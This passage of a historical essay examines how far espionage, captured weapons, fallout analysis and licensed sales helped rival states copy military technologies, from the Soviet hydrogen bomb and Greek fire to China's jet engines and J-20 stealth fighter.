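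The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that lists of things invented independently more than once often confuse a broad class of inventions with a single invention. In some of Merton's cases, the inventions were also more than ten years apart, and a lead that long could decide a war.

The objection is strong against the usual claim that eight countries invented radar. Japan's 1936 equipment could detect that an aircraft had crossed a line but not where, so it would have been little use for guiding fighters. British and German devices were much more alike, although the two countries used them differently. The objection is weaker for jet engines. Whittle's and von Ohain's designs differed in almost every part, but both could power an aircraft, and the direction of gas flow through the turbine would not have mattered to a pilot facing a jet fighter.

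## Who invented the hydrogen bomb, and what spies contributed

Five countries tested hydrogen bombs between 1952 and 1968, and weapons designers and historians have argued for decades about whether the Soviet Union invented its own. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and needs an atomic bomb to start the fusion. Each country's designers worked in secret from the others, as radar teams had in the 1930s. But Soviet physicists had papers from Klaus Fuchs, and any country with the right aircraft and laboratories could collect and analyze radioactive dust from a rival's test.

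| Country | First atomic test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 |

By this measure the United States led the Soviet Union by three years. But the American device of 1952, called Mike, needed about 80 tons of cooling equipment, and no aircraft could carry it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of a different design, the Sloika or "layer cake", which an aircraft could carry. It exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT, compared with more than 10 million tons for Mike.

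American experts decided that the Sloika was not a true hydrogen bomb, because most of its energy came from fission and its designers could not scale it up indefinitely. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out that the American Mike device also got about 80 per cent of its energy from fission. The American weapons designer J. Carson Mark did not object to the name: "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" If the Sloika counts, the American monopoly lasted nine months, and the United States had no usable hydrogen bomb during that time.

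### The idea of 1951

Until 1950, American designers followed a plan by the physicist Edward Teller, later called the Classical Super. An atomic bomb would ignite part of a large mass of fusion fuel, and the burning would spread through the rest. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950. Within months, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues showed that igniting the fuel would be far too expensive and that the burning would probably die out.

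Early in 1951 Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel, and Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation to do it. All modern hydrogen bombs use this two-stage approach, known as the Teller–Ulam design. The two men later disagreed about who deserved the credit. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super*, Teller left Ulam out of one account of the breakthrough, while Ulam's colleagues remembered him implying over lunch that Teller had done very little.

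In May 1952 Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, wrote a secret history of the work on the hydrogen bomb. He thought the discovery had come from a series of accidents, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if Soviet scientists had taken a similar course. Yet they found the same principle within two years.

### What Fuchs knew

Fuchs attended a conference on the Classical Super at Los Alamos in April 1946 and left the laboratory that June, almost five years before the breakthrough in the bomb's design. Bethe argued that Fuchs's information could only have misled the Soviet Union, because the new design was almost the opposite of what the conference had discussed. Teller replied in August 1952 that the invention was a slight modification of ideas from 1946, and that Fuchs had been at the conference while Bethe had not.

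They were also arguing about J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme. His opposition might have lost the United States a lead if Teller was right, but in Bethe's view there had been nothing worth rushing to build.

Later evidence shows that Fuchs had more than mistakes to give away, although *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) had argued otherwise from Bethe's newly declassified history. In May 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent on a design for the Super, a minor part of which used radiation to compress a small amount of fuel. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls hearing the former Soviet intelligence officer Vladimir Barkovsky say that he collected the papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. Barkovsky also showed sketches from the patent.

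Soviet physicists therefore had a form of the radiation idea three years before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough, but did not develop it. Goncharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, explains why in his history *The Race Accelerates*. Yakov Zeldovich's group was working on the Tube, a Soviet version of the Super. The group thought it could light the fuel more simply, so it kept Fuchs's arrangement as a backup and never analysed it.

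Secrecy may have contributed to the delay. In January 1949 Andrei Sakharov, who had invented the Sloika, suggested compressing it with an extra atomic charge. This was part of the answer, and Fuchs's papers contained another part. That March Beria refused to show the papers to Igor Tamm, Sakharov's group leader, so as not to involve unnecessary people. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, calls this good luck for humanity, since he thinks Sakharov would otherwise have grasped the idea. But a year later Beria had the papers sent to the Academy of Sciences for Tamm to read, and Soviet designers still took four more years to find the principle. Beria's refusal probably explains only a small part of the delay.

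The American plan that Fuchs described, the Super, led Soviet physicists to waste a good deal of effort on their own version, the Tube. The United States knew by the end of 1950 that the Super was hopeless, but the Soviets did not abandon the Tube until December 1953. News of the Super's failure would have been the most useful American secret for Fuchs to pass on at that point, but he had been arrested in February 1950.

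Fuchs's papers did have one valuable effect. They prompted the Soviet government to bring in Tamm's group, including Sakharov, in June 1948 to check the Tube calculations. Within about two months Sakharov had thought of a better approach, the Sloika, which did not draw on Fuchs's information.

### Did fallout give the secret away?

Hirsch and Mathews offered fallout as another explanation for the Soviet success. Foreign aircraft can collect debris from an explosion in the atmosphere, and scientists can learn from it roughly what kind of bomb was used. Mike's fallout contained unusual heavy elements, two of them new to science, which pointed to extreme compression. Bethe called this compression the "key to the whole business" and thought a competent Soviet group could have worked it out.

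Before the Mike test, Oppenheimer and the science administrator Vannevar Bush had feared that Soviet scientists would learn from its fallout. Bush had seen how much American scientists learned about the first Soviet atomic bomb from its debris, and he urged the secretary of state to postpone the test. Bethe also thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about the time needed to study the fallout and build a bomb.

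In 1991 a Soviet physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article in the hope of provoking Soviet designers into replying. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov replied five years later in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), denying that the Soviet side had learned anything useful from the samples. Sakharov had similarly written in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow after the Mike test to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

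Designers have an interest in denying that they copied, so documents from the time are better evidence. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes its analysis of samples from the 1954 American tests as the first systematic study of American bombs. Soviet designers had found the two-stage principle by April 1954, so a systematic study of debris from the earlier Mike test can't have led them to it, though a hasty or partial study might have.

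Even that is unlikely to have mattered, given what the Soviet designers did after Mike. In November 1953, a year after the test, the Soviet government ordered a larger single-stage bomb on Sakharov's advice. In January 1954 Sakharov and Zeldovich sketched a two-stage bomb, but they expected hot gas from the first explosion to compress the second stage. They mentioned the radiation in their memo but left it out of the calculation.

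Fallout also could not easily have shown Soviet physicists how to achieve the compression they needed. According to Bethe, it showed that a powerful compression had taken place, but Sakharov had been thinking about compression by an atomic charge since 1949. Good samples might have made his colleagues take two-stage designs seriously sooner, but they would still have had to work out for themselves how to use radiation.

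### Six pages lost on a train

John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who worked on the American hydrogen bomb, lost a much more direct description of it in January 1953. The staff of a congressional committee had secretly compiled a history of the programme, partly to discredit Oppenheimer, and sent Wheeler six pages to check, which described how the United States had overcome the obstacles to a hydrogen bomb. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) reconstructs the incident from FBI files.

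Wheeler read the pages in his bunk on an overnight train to Washington. In the morning he left an envelope behind in the lavatory, climbed on a washstand to watch the man who had gone in after him, and got the envelope back. He later found the six pages missing from it. Investigators took the railway carriage apart and questioned the porter and passengers, but never found the pages. They thought it most likely that Wheeler had failed to put them back and that someone had thrown them out with the rubbish.

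No evidence shows that the document reached Moscow. A thief would have had to take one secret paper from the envelope and leave another. Russian intelligence veterans, who have readily boasted about their atomic spies, have never claimed to have obtained it. The strongest reason for doubt is that Sakharov and Zeldovich missed the central idea in the memo of January 1954. They would hardly have done so if Soviet designers had received Wheeler's pages a year earlier.

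The same memo counts against claims that another spy gave the principle away before 1954. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) summarises one such claim, by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, about an agent at Los Alamos. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating.

A leak in the early spring of 1954 would fit the dates and explain why participants were so vague about who had the idea. Lev Feoktistov, one of the designers, recalled that rumours credited Zeldovich, Sakharov, both or someone else. Kurchatov had used stolen results to guide physicists who did not know where the results came from, so he could have done it again. Goncharov has a more ordinary explanation for the vagueness, that the work moved too quickly for anyone to write papers establishing priority. Wellerstein and Geist add that even after designing their own two-stage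 bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. That would be odd if Kurchatov or anyone else in charge had known the idea was American.

### How the Soviet designers found the principle

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a very powerful new hydrogen bomb, Bravo, in the Pacific. Soviet designers concluded from reports of the test that the Americans had an effective method. The Soviets had just proved that the Tube could not work, and they were increasingly sure that no one could enlarge a single-stage bomb enough, which left a two-stage bomb. They reviewed everything they knew and, in March and April, realised that radiation could compress the second stage.

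The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the idea about 20 months after having it. The United States had also taken about 20 months, from March 1951 to November 1952, so almost all of its three-year lead in testing came from having the idea three years earlier. Plutonium had probably been the bottleneck for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the bottleneck for the hydrogen bomb was the idea. A spy who delivered the idea in 1951 might have saved the Soviet Union up to three years.

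Even with a design that early, the Soviet Union might have had to wait for materials. By 1954 it was ready to use the idea because work on the Sloika had given it fusion fuel, methods of calculation and experienced staff. Wellerstein and Geist suggest that the Sloika also led to the idea itself, since the sketch of January 1954 shows what looks like a Sloika as the second stage. The Sloika was a poor design for a very large bomb, but working on it was much better preparation than working on the Tube.

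The evidence supports the view that Soviet scientists invented their hydrogen bomb largely independently. Espionage started some of their work and misdirected some of it, and the American tests encouraged them. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) similarly concludes that spies helped in the early years, but that Soviet scientists had many of the important ideas themselves.

### Britain, China and France

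The best evidence that fallout revealed the principle of the hydrogen bomb comes from Britain. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had found the principle by studying debris the United States gave them, for a second opinion, from the Soviet test of 1955. This account is second-hand, but Bethe had no obvious reason to invent it. The dates also fit, because Britain's first fully successful test came almost two years after the Soviet one.

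China's speed puzzled Bethe, but much of the puzzle comes from counting from its first atomic test. According to Chinese accounts, theorists began studying the hydrogen bomb around the end of 1960, almost four years before China had an atomic bomb, and a group under the physicist Yu Min found a workable principle in the autumn of 1965. The full test followed about 20 months later, the same interval as in the United States and the Soviet Union. China therefore took six and a half years from the start of theoretical work to the full test, which is not unusually fast.

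France had the atomic bomb more than four years before China but tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months after China did. France's late start on serious work explains the delay better than its limited access to fallout samples. It spent the early 1960s on plutonium bombs and the aircraft to carry them, and President de Gaulle began to press for a hydrogen bomb only around 1966. France's plant at Pierrelatte did not produce weapon-grade uranium until 1967, whereas China had used such uranium in its first bomb. Bethe noted that France collected fallout on the ground, where samples were poorer, and got none from the United States, but China got none from the United States either.

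France may also have had a hint from Britain. French participants later reported that in September 1967 William Cook, a senior British weapons scientist, let a French military attaché in London know which line of work was correct. A French engineer, Michel Carayol, had proposed the right principle that April, but his colleagues had not seen that it was better than their other ideas. If the story is true, the hint may have saved France about a year by sparing it a season of Pacific tests on the wrong design. It could not have replaced Carayol's work, because France tested its first hydrogen bomb only 11 months later.

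### What it is worth to know that a thing works

All the later countries knew from the newspapers that hydrogen bombs worked. How much the news helped depended on what a team had already ruled out. Suppose that Soviet designers had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the Tube was the way to a very large bomb, the same chance for a single-stage bomb, and 10 per cent for a two-stage bomb. The remaining 10 per cent is the chance that no method would work. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows the effect of the news:

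| Possibility | At the start | With news of a success | After the first two fail, without news | After the first two fail, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 40% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-stage bomb | 40% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-stage bomb | 10% | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| No method works | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

At the start, the news hardly changes which method looks best. Once two methods have failed, the designers can infer from the news that the third must work, and they can assign everyone to it.

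The Soviet reactions to the two American tests followed this pattern. A month after Mike, Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans had apparently tested something of the Sloika type, and demanded every effort on the Soviet version. He had learned that a large bomb was possible but was wrong about how it worked. By the time Bravo exploded, 16 months after Mike, the Soviets had abandoned the Tube and the Sloika was near its limit, so the same kind of news led the designers toward the right approach.

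Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought it very probable that without the American tests the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come "very much later". A comparison with the American program suggests a smaller effect, at least for Bravo. American designers, with no foreign success to encourage them, took up to a year to find the two-stage principle after the Super failed in 1950. Soviet designers took about four months after giving up the Tube, so the news of Bravo perhaps saved them six to eight months. This estimate could be too high, since Sakharov and Zeldovich had already sketched a two-stage bomb before Bravo. It could also be too low, since they had little enthusiasm for the idea and might have turned to something else without the news.

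Truman's announcement of January 1950 also prompted the Soviet Union to act, although nobody in the United States yet knew how to build the bomb. Soviet leaders had put off a decision until then. Within four days a committee was discussing how to speed up the work, and on 26 February the government ordered the construction of both the Sloika and the Tube.

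## When a rival had the secret and still could not build the weapon

Soviet designers tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb 20 months after thinking of it, because they already had the fuel, the methods and the staff. Other states have had much more of a rival's secret than the Soviets did, including working examples, but got little from it for decades. The Bulgars captured Byzantine flame-throwers in 812, but no source clearly shows them using one. China bought a British jet engine and the right to manufacture it, but took 28 years to certify its own version.

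### Greek fire at Mesembria

Greek fire was a burning liquid that the Byzantine navy sprayed at enemy ships from the 670s. The Byzantines kept the recipe so secret that historians still don't know it exactly, though most think it was based on crude oil. Kokoszko and Leszka's *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire* describes the usual reconstruction, in which the crew heated the liquid in an airtight container, pressurised it with a pump called a siphon, and lit it as it left the nozzle. The flame reached about 15 metres.

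In November 812 the Bulgars took the Byzantine port of Mesembria on the Black Sea and found 36 siphons for shooting Greek fire, along with a large quantity of the liquid. The historian Georgi Nikolov argues that they learned the secret from this capture. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree, because the siphons came from warships and the Bulgars had no navy. An operator also had to know how hot to make the liquid and at what pressure to release it, and modern scholars have struggled to rebuild the device. A captured sailor might have explained how to operate it. But once the captured liquid ran out, the Bulgars would have needed the recipe, and nothing suggests that anyone in Mesembria knew it.

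The evidence is thin. The account of the capture comes from one chronicler, Theophanes. The first possible Bulgar use came at least 174 years later, when the defenders of a fortress burned a Byzantine siege wall with torches, resin and unidentified fire-throwing devices. The chroniclers who described these wars were Byzantine and could easily have missed a failed experiment, so it is unclear whether the Bulgars tried to use the siphons and failed or never tried.

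### China and the Spey engine

In 1975 Rolls-Royce licensed China to build the Spey, the engine that powered British Phantom fighters. China got much of the help that Britain had withheld from the Soviet Union when selling it the Nene engine. According to Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, the engine factory at Xian acquired advanced machine tools and test equipment and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. Klimov's engineers had copied the simpler Nene in a year without any such help. China certified its version of the Spey in 2003 and began mass production only in the late 2000s.

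Much of the delay came from Chinese decisions. The factory's managers expected to learn by dismantling a few samples, so they agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from British kits. Rolls-Royce's advisers thought that only regular production would teach the factory how to build the engine. The factory kept the advisers out of its workshops, and Chinese engineers visited the advisers' hotels to ask them questions.

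The industry was also short of money and experts. China's leaders gave priority to nuclear weapons and missiles, and the engine industry had never recovered from the sudden end of Soviet training in 1960. Over 20 years, China spent only about 5 per cent of the cost of a comparable Western programme on one of its main fighter engines. Progress on the Spey came after 1996, when the factory set up a joint venture with Rolls-Royce to make engine parts. The 28 years therefore reflect bad management and neglect as well as the difficulty of the engine.

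### Russian engines and American data

China next turned to Russia. It built the Su-27 fighter under licence, then broke the agreement in 2004 to make its own version. Gilli and Gilli cite a report that the Chinese engines at one point needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, while the Su-27's engines needed one every 400. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, an improved version of the aircraft it had copied.

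China was also developing a stealth fighter, the J-20, to compete with the American F-22. Designers shape and coat a stealth aircraft so that it reflects very little radar energy back to the enemy. Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also examined the wreck of an F-117, an earlier American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in 1999.

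China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22. Its engines were too weak for it to fly faster than sound without an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. China had spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and one intended for the J-20 had exploded in a ground test.

### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli explain these troubles by the growing complexity of weapons. They argue that copying gives a rival an advantage when the rival can acquire the necessary skills and factories fairly easily and the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon becomes obsolete. In their view, both conditions held for industrial countries before 1914, but neither holds for the most advanced weapons today.

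Their argument begins with the number of parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and *n* parts make *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs:

500 parts: about 125,000 pairs

300,000 parts: about 45 billion pairs

Most pairs of components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds more possible conflicts. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

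Modern weapons also leave less room for error. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Such precise work requires equipment and training that have few civilian uses. In the First World War, by contrast, car makers could switch to making aircraft engines using much of the machinery and knowledge they already had.

The knowledge needed to build a modern weapon is spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could explain only a small part of it. Mauro Gilli told the journalist Gady that stolen designs may be out of date, omit production methods or include instructions that make no sense to an outsider. Even the United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the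 experts had left.

A country therefore needs nearly the same industry and experience to copy a modern fighter as to invent one, so copying saves little. The number of parts can't fully explain the difficulty, because Soviet industry built the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29 bomber with about 105,000 parts, in under two years. Tight tolerances and software probably matter more.

### HMS Dreadnought and the F-22

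Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing China's response to the F-22 with Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*. The Royal Navy commissioned the battleship in 1906, and its speed and long-range guns made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than ten years. The head of its navy, Admiral Tirpitz, had ignored intelligence about the British design and obstructed research on turbines.

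Germany nevertheless matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. German firms were making good turbines of their own by 1910–11. Krupp, the steel company, made 6-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as 8-inch British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British fleet hit its targets with 2.45 per cent of its shells and the German fleet with 2.3 per cent.

China had far more access to foreign technology than Germany did, but it worked on the J-20 for about 20 years, roughly as long as the United States had worked on the F-22. The article also says the J-20 was only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper, but the prices it quotes, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent.

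The comparison of development times has a bigger problem, because the American programme is a poor guide to how long China would have taken without foreign help. When China began, it had built only fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, while American companies had started the F-22 with experience of stealth aircraft. If China would have needed 30 years by itself:

time saved = 30 − 20 = 10 years

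The 30-year figure is a guess, but China could hardly have matched the American pace from so far behind without help. Foreign technology may have saved it many years, even though the J-20 arrived late and was inferior.

Germany had only brief experience with warships, but it started with excellent steel and chemical industries. Some of the difference between the two cases may therefore come from what each country could already make.

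### How good does a copy have to be?

*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) debates the argument in the journal that published it. The two most important objections are that a rival may need only a weapon that is good enough, and that battleships and stealth fighters may be a poor guide to other weapons.

Kazianis (2026), in *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat US Military*, supports the first objection with an equation from 1916, usually called Lanchester's square law:

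fighting strength = quality × number²

By this rule, a force outnumbered three to one needs aircraft nine times as good. China has about 500 J-20s, and the United States built 187 F-22s, so each F-22 would have to be worth about seven J-20s:

(500 ÷ 187)² ≈ 7.1

This calculation leaves out the American F-35s. The equation also assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at every enemy, which stealth is designed to prevent.

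The political scientist Robert Farley noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Andrea and Mauro Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place may be worth little, because a tiny flaw can reveal an aircraft to the enemy. Their argument is good if China's J-20 has to fight American F-22s, but weaker if the J-20 faces a country that flies older fighters.

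A rival can also counter a weapon with a cheaper one instead of copying it. Gady pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs about $1 million or less, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli answered that China was also building expensive carriers and fighters, which suggests that it did not think missiles were enough.

Theft still seems to have saved time on other weapons late in the Cold War. Cheung and colleagues report a 1985 CIA estimate that stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five years for those at an early one. The estimate covers thousands of projects, including many much less complicated than a stealth fighter.

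### Chinese fighters and engines in 2026

China's fighter industry has improved greatly since 2019. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) reports that China has also launched a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier. Only the United States had done this before.

China has largely stopped depending on Russian engines for the J-20. At the 2018 Zhuhai air show, three of the four J-20s used Russian engines. A version with Chinese engines appeared there in 2021 (Li, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*, 2026). *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the Chinese WS-10C is now the main engine for new J-20s. *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026) describes China making the same change on a carrier fighter, the J-15T.

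The WS-15, the engine designed for the J-20, is still late. Its reported thrust is 36,000 to 40,000 pounds, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the best versions of the WS-10, and its designers intended it to allow supercruise. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023, but the upgraded J-20As that rehearsed at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10 engines. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may have problems, or that the air force may consider the later WS-10s good enough.

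A commentator quoted by Li says that Chinese engines already let the J-20 cruise at supersonic speed, but this claim comes from state media and is hard to reconcile with the continuing work on the WS-15 engine. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), as quoted by the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, forecasts that engine progress "will likely be gradual".

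The F-22 has had supercruise since 2005, so the American lead in such engines may already exceed 20 years. The complexity argument has held up well on engines, but it was less useful for predicting whether China could build a large stealth force without the best ones. Gilli and Gilli said, however, that they were not claiming China was "destined to fail".

If copying a fighter requires nearly the same industry as inventing one, as they argue, a country that finishes the copy should be close to designing its own. China began testing two new tailless combat aircraft in December 2024. *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026) describes continuing changes to one of them, and the Pentagon thinks both could be in service by 2035.

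### Skills, industry and a moving leader

A lack of skills delayed China's Spey engine more than anything else. The factory had the drawings and machines, but it built too few engines to learn from its mistakes. A recipient can gain the skills if it keeps producing, as China did with its later engines, but this may take decades.

A lack of industry or materials can stop a project even when the recipient understands the design. In the Cold War, an American spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. A missing machine can be easier to replace than missing experience, if someone will sell it. Access to raw materials may also have mattered for Greek fire. The Byzantines got crude oil from the north-eastern coast of the Black Sea. Kokoszko and Leszka think the Byzantines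 themselves may have forgotten the recipe by the early 13th century, as they lost access to the ingredients.

A recipient can also succeed in copying a weapon only after the leader has replaced it. The Spey engine was already near the end of its service life when China bought the licence, and China certified its copy two years before the F-22 entered service. The United States made it easier for China to catch up in stealth fighters by ending F-22 production in 2011. Chinese factories could then keep adding fighters while the F-22 total stayed at 187.

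## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the historical cases in order of the leader's date. Where a rival copied a particular weapon, the dates refer to that weapon. Most estimates of time saved are rough.

| Technology and rival | Leader's date | Rival's date | Main channel | Other channels | What the rival already had | What it still had to build | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
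| Greek fire, Bulgars | 670s | No clear use | Capture | None known | No navy | The recipe, trained operators | None known |
| *Dreadnought*, Germany | 1906 | 1909–11 | Independent invention | None important | Steel and armour industry | Large turbines | Unknown |
| Pulsed radar, Britain | December 1934 | June 1935 | Independent invention | None | Radio physicists | Stations and a reporting system | None |
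| Jet engine, Germany | April 1937 | 1937 | Independent invention | None shown | Heinkel's money and workshops | Steady combustion | None |
| Magnetron, United States | February 1940 | From September 1940 | Gift | None | Electronics industry | Complete radar sets | Unknown |
| V-2, Soviet Union | October 1942 | October 1948 | Migration | Capture | Designers of small rockets | Plants and Soviet-made parts | About 3 years |
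| Magnetron radar, Germany | Early 1943 | April 1945 | Capture | Independent invention | Rights to a similar valve | Microwave equipment | Unknown |
| B-29, Soviet Union | June 1944 | 1948–49 | Capture | Sale | Aircraft designers, a suitable engine | New materials and electronics | 2–4 years |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | July 1945 | August 1949 | Espionage | Capture, migration | Strong physicists | Mines, reactors, plants | 1–2 years |
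| Atomic bomb, Britain | July 1945 | October 1952 | Gift | Migration | Strong physicists | Reactors, plants | Unknown |
| Nene engine, Soviet Union | By 1946 | December 1947 | Sale | Capture, migration | Experienced engine designers | Blade alloys, production methods | 2–3 years |
| Atomic bomb, China | August 1949 | October 1964 | Gift | Migration | A few trained scientists | The weapon, unfinished plants | Unknown |
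| Hydrogen bomb, Soviet Union | November 1952 | November 1955 | Independent invention | Espionage | Atomic bombs, fusion fuel | A two-stage design | Perhaps 6–8 months, from news of a test |
| Sidewinder, Soviet Union | 1956 | 1960 | Capture | Gift, perhaps espionage | Missile designers | Propellant, seeker | 3–4 years |
| R-2 missile, China | By 1957 | November 1960 | Gift | Migration | Mostly new graduates | Nearly a whole industry | Unknown |
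| Atomic bomb, Israel | February 1960 | 1967 | Sale or gift | None known | A small research reactor | The weapon itself | Unknown |
| Atomic bomb, Pakistan | 1966 | 1990 | Gift | Espionage | Weak industry | Working centrifuges, the weapon | Unknown |
| Spey engine, China | By 1975 | 2003 | Sale | None | A neglected engine industry | Production skill | Unknown |
| Stealth fighter, China | 2005 | 2017 | Espionage | Capture, sale | Fighters of old Soviet design | Engines, precise manufacturing | Perhaps 10 years (a guess) |

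Six of the seven estimates of time saved are for the Soviet Union, which had good designers and a government willing to spend heavily, so they may be a poor guide to what other countries gained. The figure for the Soviet atomic bomb has some outside support. According to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission thought Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a later estimate of six months to two years.

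### Four claims about the cases

Rivals usually used more than one channel. They did so in 12 of the 19 cases, and the true number may be higher because Greek fire and Israel's bomb are poorly documented. Radar fits this pattern least well, because several countries developed it in secret from one another and had only published research in common.

A channel such as spying or capture usually speeds up only the step it addresses. Kurchatov had detailed information from Los Alamos, but as The New York Review of Books recounts, the Soviet Union still had to get uranium from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. The Soviet hydrogen bomb fits this pattern least well, because Fuchs's papers helped with a step they did not cover. The design they described was unworkable, but they led to Sakharov's group joining the project.

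Outside help probably saves the most time for countries that are still years from success but have enough skill and industry to use what they receive. A country two years from success can save at most two years. The CIA estimated in 1985 that stolen Western technology brought larger savings to projects at an early stage. China's copy of the R-2 missile is the strongest counterexample to the common claim that recipients close to success gain most, because an academy of new graduates could hardly have built the missile alone. That claim is more accurate about how reliably a country can use help.

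A country that copies an existing version tends to stay behind, because the leader keeps improving its technology. The Tu-4 was obsolete within a few years, and the Spey was old before China could build it. The Nene fits this pattern least well, because Klimov used it to improve a more powerful engine of his own, and MiG-15s were soon outperforming most American fighters. Being behind also may not matter much. The first Soviet atomic bomb copied a four-year-old design but still ended the American monopoly.

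### MacKenzie and Spinardi on tacit knowledge

Five later nuclear programmes had more information than the first one but took longer to produce a test, which suggests that information was not all they lacked. A 1995 article by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), compares how long each country took to get from a full programme to a test. The United States took three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France five each, China about nine and India about ten.

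These figures are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they look. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, usually with less money than the Americans had, and this may have determined when it finished. MacKenzie accepts that we can't tell from the record how long the design work alone would take. The extra information did help Soviet scientists in one way, because knowing that a plutonium bomb had worked let them safely concentrate on plutonium first.

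Staff numbers are better evidence because they show how badly physicists underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men and about as many younger ones could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. By 1945 Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff. British planners in 1944 expected their postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons, even though more than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the Soviet weapons laboratory, officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

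Even Americans had trouble designing nuclear weapons at a new laboratory. The Livermore laboratory in California opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, but few of its staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests failed, and one did not even destroy the tower that held the bomb. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new. The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, which suggests that a careful team can acquire the skill by itself if it takes the time.

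MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that these left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the explosion's actual force. They therefore also relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a secret textbook and couldn't. A new designer with a good physics degree needed about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 good designers.

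The designers had a motive for saying this. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and if only testing can maintain the skill, that is a good argument against a ban. But colleagues who supported a ban agreed that the skill mattered. A bigger problem with the evidence is that most of the people interviewed had worked on small, finely balanced weapons. A country building its first bomb can accept a larger design with more margin for error, which needs less judgement.

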